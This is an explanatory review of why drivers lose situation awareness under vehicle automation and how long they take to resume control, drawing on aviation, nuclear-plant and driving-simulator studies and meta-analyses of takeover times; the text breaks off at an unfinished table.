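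Cars are usually far more reliable than Parasuraman's computer. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still impair performance when automation that is at least 99 per cent reliable fails completely. They did not test this, but a driver whose car has steered correctly through every bend for a month has good reason to expect it to steer through the next one.

### Watching instead of deciding

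According to a talk published by NASA, people fail in two ways when automation breaks down. They either do not notice that something is wrong, or they notice but do not understand what is wrong. The vigilance decrement and complacency both explain the first failure.

Endsley and Kiris investigated this second kind of failure in 1995. They gave participants a navigation task in which a computer program, an expert system, helped with the decisions. Participants had different levels of control, from doing the task manually to leaving it to the program. The expert system then failed, and they had to decide without it. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide, and how much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept.

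The loss of awareness was mainly in comprehension. People took in the basic information but did not work out what it meant. If they had stopped paying attention or checking, they should have missed the information as well. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, in which a person follows decisions made by the automation. They inferred this cause from the pattern of results, so the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

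A person choosing a route has to compare the options and predict how each would turn out, which builds the working storage that Bainbridge described. If a computer chooses the route, she can approve it as long as she sees nothing obviously wrong. Kaber and Endsley make a similar point about control rooms, where a passive operator may scan the same displays as someone in control but does none of the planning or choosing. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, also found poorer awareness and fault handling with more automation in a simulated chemical plant.

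The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how long a crew can take to regain comprehension. The pilots meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight management system. In the system's database, R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice they were off course. Endsley reports that they then spent several minutes trying to work out what the automation had done, which she attributes to a loss of comprehension. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close they were to the mountains.

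This mechanism is a problem for drivers even when they follow the manual exactly. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies the finding to a driver who is "on the loop", watching the road while the car drives. She may be aware of the cars around her but understand less about how the situation is changing than if she were driving. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to programmers who review code written by AI agents. They can become so detached from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

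Passive processing is therefore harder to fix than the other mechanisms. A rest break or a stronger warning may restore a driver's attention, but neither gives her the understanding she would have gained by making the decisions herself.

### Lost feedback and divided attention

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller may keep correcting for a fault until the fault is too large to control, so the operator never sees it growing. Something similar happened in 1985, when an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. Kaber and Endsley (who give the airline as Air China and the year as 1989) explain that the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust and the pilot did not realise there was a problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew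 regained control.

A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side. Drivers get similar information through the steering wheel when a crosswind pushes the car or a tyre goes soft. If the car makes the corrections itself, the driver may not notice the problem until she takes the wheel and immediately has to steer against an unexpected force.

Lost feedback and passive processing are difficult to separate in an experiment, because someone who stops steering also stops deciding where to steer. The China Airlines case is a clearer example of lost feedback than most, because the autopilot's corrections masked the failure. But the crew could have seen the loss of thrust on their instruments, and the NASA talk uses the same incident as an example of complacency.

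McWilliams and Ward report that drivers are also more likely to use a smartphone or do some other non-driving task during partial automation. This takes their attention off the road immediately, and it may also be a result of the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021), a research review, describes drivers in this state as easily distracted and likely to start doing something else.

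But distraction cannot be the whole explanation. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies in which drivers had another task or were free to choose one, and the remaining studies still found that drivers became less vigilant. Taking away a driver's phone would remove one cause of lost awareness, but she would still be supervising a car in which she rarely has to intervene.

### Does the loss grow with time?

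These mechanisms make different predictions about how long a driver can use automation before her awareness suffers:

| Mechanism | When the loss should begin | What should happen as automation continues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive processing | As soon as she stops making the decisions | Her earlier knowledge of the traffic goes out of date, probably within minutes |
| Lost feedback | As soon as she lets go of the controls | Little change, unless a hidden fault is growing |
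| Non-driving task | As soon as she starts the task | She may start more such tasks as she gets bored |
| Vigilance decrement | Within the first 15 minutes or so | It levels off |
| Complacency | After 10 to 20 minutes in the laboratory | It may deepen over months of reliable operation |
| Skill decay | After a long period without practice | It continues until she practises again |

If drivers lose awareness mainly through the immediate mechanisms, a driver who has used automation for two minutes may be nearly as unprepared as one who has used it for an hour. Regular periods of manual driving should help a good deal if the loss is mainly gradual.

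A separate experiment by Parasuraman in the 1992 report suggests that short periods of automation may not make people worse at a job when they take it back. In it, 18 people did the same three jobs manually for ten minutes, let the computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then took it back. They went through this cycle four times. Their performance after taking the job back was not significantly worse than before. But the researchers averaged performance over the whole ten minutes that followed, so we can learn little from the result about the first few seconds, which matter most in a takeover. Also, only six people handed each job to the computer.

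The driving studies that McWilliams and Ward review generally suggest that the loss grows with time, at least over the first half hour or so. Few of them measured this by comparing drives of different lengths. Only three of the 20 papers in their table list more than one length. One used drives of 2, 5 and 10 minutes, another 10 and 30, and the third up to 50. The others could still look for changes within a single drive, as Greenlee and colleagues did. The longest drive in the table lasted an hour, and only two papers tested people on real roads.

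An hour is short compared with what drivers may face. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partially automated car on real roads, in which the driver needed to step in once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at 110 km/h. One of the 40-minute simulator studies in their table had 15 critical events, or about one every three minutes. Drivers in such a study have far more reason to stay alert than drivers on a real motorway, so such studies may well underestimate how much awareness people lose.

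## Does more automation always make recovery worse?

If people lose awareness because a machine does their work, they should lose more of it, and have more trouble taking over, as the machine does more. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that guides surgeons during an operation (DOA stands for degree of automation). Surgeons should work faster and more accurately with a version that does more for them as long as the software is right, but do worse with it than with a simpler version when the software is wrong.

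This would leave designers with an awkward choice, since each improvement in everyday performance would make the rare failures more dangerous.

### What counts as more automation

Researchers split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over any of these stages to a greater or lesser extent. A talk published by NASA illustrates this with a cockpit aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft:

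| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the situation | Shows all the nearby aircraft | Shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat |
| Deciding what to do | Suggests options, such as climbing or turning left | Chooses one, and sometimes carries it out |

One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more at the same stage or also takes over a later stage. This definition ranks systems but doesn't measure how far apart they are. It also can't rank a system that does nearly all the analysis against one that does only a little analysis but helps with the decision.

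A blind-spot warning light helps the driver gather and analyse information. Partial and conditional automation both extend to the last stage, because the car decides how to steer and then steers.

### What the laboratory experiments found

Endsley and Kaber compared ten levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), on the scale that puts supervisory control at level nine. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all. Each student did four ten-minute trials, as Kaber and Endsley describe. The automation cut out three times, for a minute each time, in two of the trials, and the students answered SAGAT questions in the other two.

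Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made all the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They had more trouble recovering from a failure after working at levels 3 and 8, which let them queue up boxes for the computer. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who were planning ahead paid less attention to what was happening at the time. Level 3 combined good routine performance with poor recovery, but it is one of the least automated levels on the scale, so a designer who assumed that recovery gets worse with each level would have thought it fairly safe.

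Students understood the state of the task better when the computer made or shared the choice of what to do next (levels 6, 8, 9 and 10) than when they controlled everything by hand. Endsley and Kiris had found the opposite four years earlier, when people who left decisions to a program understood less. Choosing between boxes takes time, so the students may have used the time they saved to look at the rest of the screen.

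Wickens and colleagues rest their case on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Onnasch led in 2014. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most, with manual control at the bottom. They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless they differed significantly. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order):

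τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D)(C + D + T)]

Here C is the number of pairs in which the more automated version scored higher, D the number in which it scored lower, and T the number of ties. Suppose people perform better with a highly automated version than with either a simpler version or manual control, and those two tie. Then C is 2, D is 0, T is 1, and tau is 2/√6, or 0.82. The team averaged tau across the experiments:

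| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking the task back | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the harm. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Awareness fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four, and rose in two.

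The harms rose most sharply where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The team attributes this to people keeping the awareness they need for when the automation fails if they choose actions themselves. That fits the account of passive processing, but at most three of the six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

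Ranks also discard information. A small experiment that misses a real effect scores zero, the same as a large one that finds no effect. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, students clearly had more trouble recovering after two of the levels of automation, but those levels were far apart on the scale, so the experiment scored only 0.03 for recovery.

The team concluded that no middle level of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks. Where recovery matters, they recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, which is difficult in a car that steers itself.

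### Nuclear operators and a stuck valve

Students can learn to eliminate boxes in minutes, but nuclear operators need a licence. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. The meta-analysis scored none of the four as showing a significant loss of awareness or poorer recovery. (It had no recovery score for the pilots, though, and its introduction cites their experiment as an example of the trade-off.)

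Operators in nuclear control rooms follow long procedures to test equipment and deal with faults. A computer can guide them through a procedure, and more automated versions can carry out some of the steps themselves. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed two experiments from 2002 that used such systems.

One took place in a French simulator. More automation made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the system, and the reported statistics suggest that there were only six of them. (A summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.)

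The other experiment used licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents this experiment as its test of the lumberjack effect. Eight three-person crews each ran four scenarios, one with a manual procedure and three with increasing degrees of automation.

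In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. A relief valve stuck open during the test, and the crew should have isolated it by closing a block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak, then triggered the relief system again, as did a later automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the crew needed to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

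The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' response times, performance or workload. Their awareness scores rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that awareness should fall. This trend accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the scores.

### Why didn't the operators do worse?

Eight crews is a small sample, and Wickens and colleagues argue that the experiment may have had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios, which raised the power to 0.94. Response times and performance still did not differ significantly. A large effect therefore seems unlikely in this kind of task, though a modest one is possible.

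Low statistical power better explains the results of some of the other realistic experiments. One of the experiments with military personnel had only six participants. They tended to respond more slowly to unreliable automation when it did more of the work, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the difference was not significant, so the meta-analysis scored it as zero.

The evidence for the crews' higher awareness is less convincing than that for their steady performance. The operators rated the importance of various readings, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. An operator could know from training that a valve is important without knowing that it is open. The operators also gave their ratings after each scenario, when they had had time to work out what was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method to avoid interrupting the crews, but someone who takes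 over needs to know what is happening when the fault occurs.

The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance did not suffer, while Wickens and colleagues think they deserve more weight. The reports might reflect a real problem that the crews worked around, or a dislike of an unfamiliar system.

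Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that a valve failed, not the automation, and it would not be surprising if a working procedure system helped operators deal with a faulty valve. They also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improved it.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that this definition of failure is too narrow. Automation can work as designed and still cause trouble, such as when a sensor gives it false data. In 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 to cut the engines to idle too early on the approach to Amsterdam, and the aircraft crashed. In the nuclear experiment, the stuck valve also affected the automation, because it kept the procedure system from going on to its next step.

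A driver faces something similar when roadworks close her lane. Nothing in the car is broken, but the automation can't continue, so the broader definition seems more useful for driving. But the nuclear crews had a much easier handover. They had colleagues to help them, and each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so it can't have been much of a surprise by the end, although some crews still failed to find the solution.

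Expertise can't fully explain the results, since the engineers in the French simulator did not show the trade-off in recovery either. A realistic task doesn't always remove the drawbacks of automation either. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but it lowered awareness, as it did in Le Blanc and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* found that workload in rail signalling fell with more automation, even during disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level.

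In realistic work, it is also harder to say what "more automation" means. To check how experts had ranked six nuclear scenarios, Jamieson and Skraaning counted and timed what the automatic devices did in each, but they could get almost any ranking depending on the formula. According to a report they quote, several airlines wrote policies with fixed levels of automation and then gave them up, because pilots combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other systems in ways that do not form a single scale.

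The nuclear experiments are good evidence that more automation does not always make recovery worse. They are much weaker evidence about sudden handovers, in which one person has a few seconds to take over from a machine that had been doing everything.

### Drivers who look and drivers who don't

Automation's effect on drivers' awareness depends largely on what they do with the attention it frees up. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, while a highly automated car also steers. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (de Winter and colleagues, 2014), a review of the evidence, found that drivers using either system can be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they try to be or if a researcher asks them to look for things. If they do non-driving tasks instead, their awareness falls below that of manual drivers.

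A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road to steer. A driver in a highly automated car has more opportunity to look away, so the same system could make one driver more aware and another less. The driver with the tablet would probably have known about the van if she had spent those twenty minutes watching the traffic. More recent studies also have mixed results. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that drivers looked away from the road much more often during partial automation in some studies but not in others.

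This could explain why awareness rose among the students eliminating boxes, who had nothing else to do. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2014 meta-analysis found no clear difference between experiments with one task and those with several. If awareness can either rise or fall with automation, researchers testing the lumberjack effect need to say beforehand which they expect, because otherwise they can explain any result.

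### Do "awareness" and "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel raised a more basic version of this problem in their 2004 paper *Human factors and folk models*. They use complacency as their main example of a concept that only seems to explain behaviour. They argue that such concepts swap one label for another instead of breaking behaviour down into things researchers can measure. They also think that no evidence could prove these concepts wrong, and that people stretch them to cover situations they don't fit.

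Suppose a driver changes lanes and hits a van. If an investigator says she did so because she had lost situation awareness, and his evidence for that loss is the collision itself, his explanation is circular.

The same criticism applies to the 2014 meta-analysis. It used direct measures such as SAGAT, but it also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of low awareness. Researchers can't then use those errors to show that low awareness makes people handle failures badly.

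Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. De Winter and Eisma revived the critique in 2024, citing findings that measures of awareness correlate poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the field against their paper and describes the 2008 reply as having thoroughly debunked the critique.

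"Debunked" is too strong, but Dekker and Hollnagel also overstated their case. Parasuraman's experiments could have counted against complacency if people had caught as many failures when the computer's reliability was constant as when it varied. Dekker later helped draw predictions from the theory of complacency and test them on Dutch pilots' accounts of automation surprise, which would make little sense if no evidence could prove the theory wrong. The complaint about labels is stronger, because Parasuraman's early experiments did not measure how often people checked the gauges.

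Defenders and critics of situation awareness would look for different evidence. The defenders need a measure, taken before a failure, that predicts how well people will recover from it. The measure should also explain something that workload and trust don't. A modest correlation with performance would not refute the defenders, but a correlation close to zero in situations where understanding ought to help would be a serious problem for them.

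Dekker and Hollnagel would want more specific measurements, such as how often a driver checked her mirror and whether that was often enough for the traffic around her. Their later work also moves away from treating awareness as something inside one person's head. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts research that judges an individual's thinking against a norm with research on how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Hollnagel and Dekker trace the habit of treating people as parts of a system back to Newton and to Julien Offray de la Mettrie, who compared people to machines in 1747. From this point of view, researchers who found a low SAGAT score would also need to know what the car had shown the driver and what she had reason to expect.

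A takeover experiment could provide both kinds of evidence. Researchers could record where drivers look and what the car shows them. They could stop some runs to ask the driver whether there is a van in the next lane, and let other runs continue and see which drivers pull out in front of it.

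## How long do drivers take to resume control when asked?

In most takeover experiments, researchers put people in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself for a while, sound a warning, and time how long each person takes to steer or brake. The average across this research is a little under three seconds. But drivers take longer when the warning gives them more time to respond, so the average depends on which emergencies the researchers stage. Some people also take several times as long as others.

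### Five seconds or seven

*"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an early version of this experiment, run in a BMW simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the automation was flawless and they didn't need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over.

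After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident straight ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7. They could stop in their lane or move to the middle one, but they had to check their mirrors and blind spot to know it was free.

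A separate group drove the same route manually and got no warning sound. The takeover times below are those Liang and colleagues report for the experiment, and the distances are calculated from the speed.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the accident | 167 m | 233 m |
| Average takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Distance covered before the first input | 70 m | 96 m |
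| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over acted about 0.8 seconds later than those given 5, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. The 5-second group had less road in which to stop or steer, so they spent less time looking around and checked their mirrors and blind spot less often. They also braked more, which gave them time to think but would have endangered anyone close behind. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder.

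The evidence that the shorter budget made responses worse comes mainly from these choices, by a small number of people. Peak acceleration, which measures how hard a driver braked or swerved, did not differ significantly between the 15 drivers with 5 seconds and the 13 with 7. (The researchers left out four drivers who had been paying unusual attention to the road.)

People who had been using automation braked or swerved two to three times as hard as manual drivers, and even those given 7 seconds to respond were rougher than manual drivers given 5. However, only five manual drivers with the 5-second budget remained in the analysis, and one of them had reacted before the accident came into view.

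Few drivers in either automation group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. If a car had been in the blind spot, some of them might have hit it despite an acceptable takeover time.

### The average across 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies published up to 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. It remains the usual baseline for newer work. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in that time.

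Individual average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down 60 seconds before handing over control. Near the low end, people who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took an average of 0.87 seconds. Both count as takeover times, although the situations were very different.

The overall average therefore depends on the mix of situations, and would be higher if researchers had staged more planned handovers and fewer urgent situations. At least 295 of the 520 averages came from urgent situations, in which the driver would otherwise crash within 8 seconds or had instructions to react as fast as possible. Those averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.03 for moderately urgent situations and 3.95 where there was little or no urgency.

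To find out what makes drivers faster or slower to resume control, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions that came from the same study and differed in one respect. These comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between laboratories.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Non-driving task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
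| Visual non-driving task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s* |
| Sound instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s* |
| Vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s* |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s* |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s* |

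The asterisks mark comparisons with five or fewer studies. The statistical test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot reach significance with so few, however large the effect, so these figures are provisional. A silent dashboard icon probably still works less well than a sound for someone looking at a tablet.

Holding a device delays a takeover far more than looking at one, partly because the driver has to put the device down and move her hands to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which people took longer to change arm posture than to notice and understand the warning. They recommend that cars not let drivers use handheld devices if an urgent takeover could follow, and suggest a mounted display instead.

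The effect of practice makes takeover times across the literature harder to apply to everyday driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the times come from drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. A driver who has not had a takeover request in two months is more like a participant making a first takeover than a second. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 metres in the one second by which first and second takeover times differ.

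### A formula for takeover time

Zhang and colleagues also fitted one model to all 520 averages. It estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, and allows for the fact that times from the same study tend to resemble each other. If T is the average takeover time in seconds, then:

ln T = 1.0620 + 0.2850A − 0.2129S − 0.1801V + 0.0975L + 0.2310H − 0.4658U − 0.2193M + 0.1821R + study term + error

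Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each capital letter on the right equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because the left side is a logarithm, each condition multiplies the predicted time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds.

| Term | Equals 1 when | Multiplies the time by |
|---|---|---|
| A | The car has conditional or higher automation | 1.33 |
| S | The takeover request includes a sound | 0.81 |
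| V | The takeover request includes vibration | 0.84 |
| L | The driver's non-driving task is visual | 1.10 |
| H | She is holding a device | 1.26 |
| U | Urgency is high (a collision within 8 seconds, or an instruction to react at once) | 0.63 |
| M | Urgency is medium (8 to 15 seconds, or a possible risk to others) | 0.80 |
| R | She has to take another road user into account | 1.20 |

The constant, 1.0620, corresponds to 2.89 seconds. This is the prediction for a driver using partial automation who has no visual task and nothing in her hands, gets no sound or vibration, and faces neither urgency nor traffic. The study term captures whatever makes one experiment's times longer or shorter than another's for reasons the model leaves out, such as the driving speed or the loudness of the warning. The error term covers the remaining differences within a study. (The full model also has terms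 for studies that failed to report a condition. They are zero here.)

The driver with the novel is using conditional automation, hears a chime, and is reading on a tablet that she holds. She has ten seconds, which counts as medium urgency, and she has to allow for the van:

ln T = 1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 + 0.2310 − 0.2193 + 0.1821 = 1.4254

T = e^1.4254 ≈ 4.2 seconds

That is somewhat longer than the 3.5 seconds invented for her timeline. At 120 km/h she would cover 139 metres before doing anything. If the tablet sat in a holder on the dashboard, H would be 0, and the predicted time would fall to 3.3 seconds and the distance to 110 metres.

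Such a prediction is not precise to the second decimal place. The variance of the study term is 0.1357, so its standard deviation is about 0.37 on the logarithmic scale. A study one standard deviation above the mean would therefore report takeover times 45 per cent longer than the model predicts. The average for a group of drivers in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.9 to 6.0 seconds, and individual drivers would vary more than that.

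### Does traffic make drivers slower?

In Zhang and colleagues' model, having to allow for another road user adds 20 per cent to takeover time, as one would expect if the driver has to find a gap. An experiment by Körber and others, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, also found that drivers took longer when there were more vehicles around the car. Young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. Older drivers' times rose by similar amounts.

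A newer meta-analysis suggests the opposite. In 2025, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens pooled 51 studies of takeovers from partial and conditional automation. They used meta-regression, which identifies study features associated with longer or shorter average takeover times. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives the resulting equation, in which each step up in traffic volume reduces the average takeover time by 0.684 seconds.

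The findings may conflict partly because the studies measure traffic differently. Zhang and colleagues coded whether the driver had to consider other road users when choosing a response, such as cars in the lane she might move into. The Athens variable is traffic volume, from free flow upwards. A driver in a dense, slow queue may only need to brake, and a busy road gives her more reason to glance up before any warning. Sekadakis and Yannis think greater attentiveness is the likely explanation, which is plausible, especially in partial automation, where drivers are supposed to be watching anyway.

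But a comparison between studies can also produce the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in their own data. Takeovers that demanded a complex decision seemed to be faster than those that only required the driver to stay in her lane, because researchers tended to put complex decisions into urgent scenarios, and urgency speeds drivers up. If the studies with heavy traffic also differed from the rest in speed, road type or the manoeuvre they required, the traffic coefficient could easily include some of the effects of those differences.

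Other parts of the Athens equation suggest that something of the kind happened:

- Urgent takeovers take 2.318 seconds longer in the equation, whereas urgency shortened times in all of Zhang and colleagues' analyses. The equation also includes the time budget, which overlaps heavily with urgency, and a regression has trouble separating two overlapping variables.
- Each extra lane adds 0.898 seconds, and an unequal number of men and women among the participants adds 0.900. It is hard to see why the sex of the other participants should delay anybody by almost a second.

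The BMW experiment offers a rough test of the equation. It involved a warning, high urgency, conditional automation, three lanes, light traffic, 5 seconds to spare, and mostly male participants with an average age of 27.6. If the traffic variable starts at zero and the other values are entered at face value, the equation gives 6.7 seconds. The drivers took 2.10 seconds. If they had taken 6.7, they would have hit the accident well before braking.

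Sekadakis acknowledges substantial inconsistencies between the studies, including in how they define a takeover. The equation may still describe reasonably well which kinds of study report short times. For a driver who has to change lanes, though, Körber's experiment is the better guide, because the researchers changed the traffic and kept the rest of the situation the same. An experiment that varied traffic density in partial automation and recorded how often drivers looked up before the warning could show whether the Athens explanation also holds.

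### Drivers who wait because they can

Nearly all of these experiments put people under pressure, but most handovers on a real journey need not be emergencies. If a car can drive itself only on motorways, for example, the exit where the driver must take over is known well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested non-urgent handovers. Twenty-six people in a simulator, travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and took back control when the car prompted them, with no hazard present.

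Claims Journal (2017) reported that the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car would travel 63 metres during the quickest response and 857 metres during the slowest. Drivers reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more, than those monitoring the driving. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer, Stanton and colleagues, puts the median response time without time pressure 2.1 to 3.5 seconds above the median under time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

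The driver who took 25.7 seconds to resume control may first have finished a paragraph, folded the newspaper and moved the seat forward, which was reasonable with nothing in the way. That time doesn't show how quickly the driver could have taken the wheel. Zhang and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing a driver's ability to respond quickly from her motivation to do so, a distinction Heikki Summala drew in a review of braking times in manual driving. Takeover time reflects both, and measuring it alone can't separate them.

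Several findings make more sense in this light. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues report the average takeover times for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over took almost three times as long as drivers given 3, and slower physical reactions are unlikely to explain the difference. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, a meta-analysis of 36 papers, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) also found that takeover time rises with the time budget. The pattern did not hold throughout two experiments in Liang and colleagues' review. In the one by Wu and others, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with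 11 seconds, then fell slightly to 3.08 with 15. In the one by Huang and Pitts, it hardly changed between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds.

Simple reactions slow with age, yet Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of around 70. This is possibly because cautious older drivers take over promptly when younger ones would wait. Older drivers may also become less absorbed in whatever they are doing.

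A longer takeover time can be a sign of a safer takeover. In another part of his dissertation, Sekadakis compared an ordinary dashboard with one that gave clearer messages through sight, sound and touch. With the clearer display, drivers recognised the request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover, and they had fewer close encounters with other vehicles. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the Athens university, the 51-study meta-analysis linked short takeover times to harder acceleration and less steady lane-keeping.

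When drivers have plenty of time to respond, their takeover times overstate the minimum they need. Takeover times under a tight deadline show how fast drivers can move, but understate how long a careful takeover would take. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average takeover time, and should focus on giving drivers more time.

### The driver who is slower than average

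Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking much longer. A carmaker that reads an average of 2.72 seconds and allows 5 can tell little from that average about how many drivers will need more time. For this reason, the University of Southampton, where Eriksson and Stanton were based, urged designers to consider the whole range of times in *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

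Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, studied a group for whom this matters. Older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, according to Liang and colleagues. Younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61. If the older drivers' times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times in which the logarithms form a bell curve, these two numbers are enough to estimate the tail:

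σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln 4.33 − σ²/2 = 1.383

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.383) / 0.407 = 1.38 standard deviations above μ. About 8 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation for 10 seconds gives about 1 per cent.

A driver who first touches the brake as the time budget expires has still failed, because she has no time left for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment with margins of 3 to 6 seconds between takeover and the system limit. Drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate, and the last column of the table uses that figure.

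| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not acted when it expires | Drivers with less than 4 s left when they act, or who have not acted |
|---|---|---|---|
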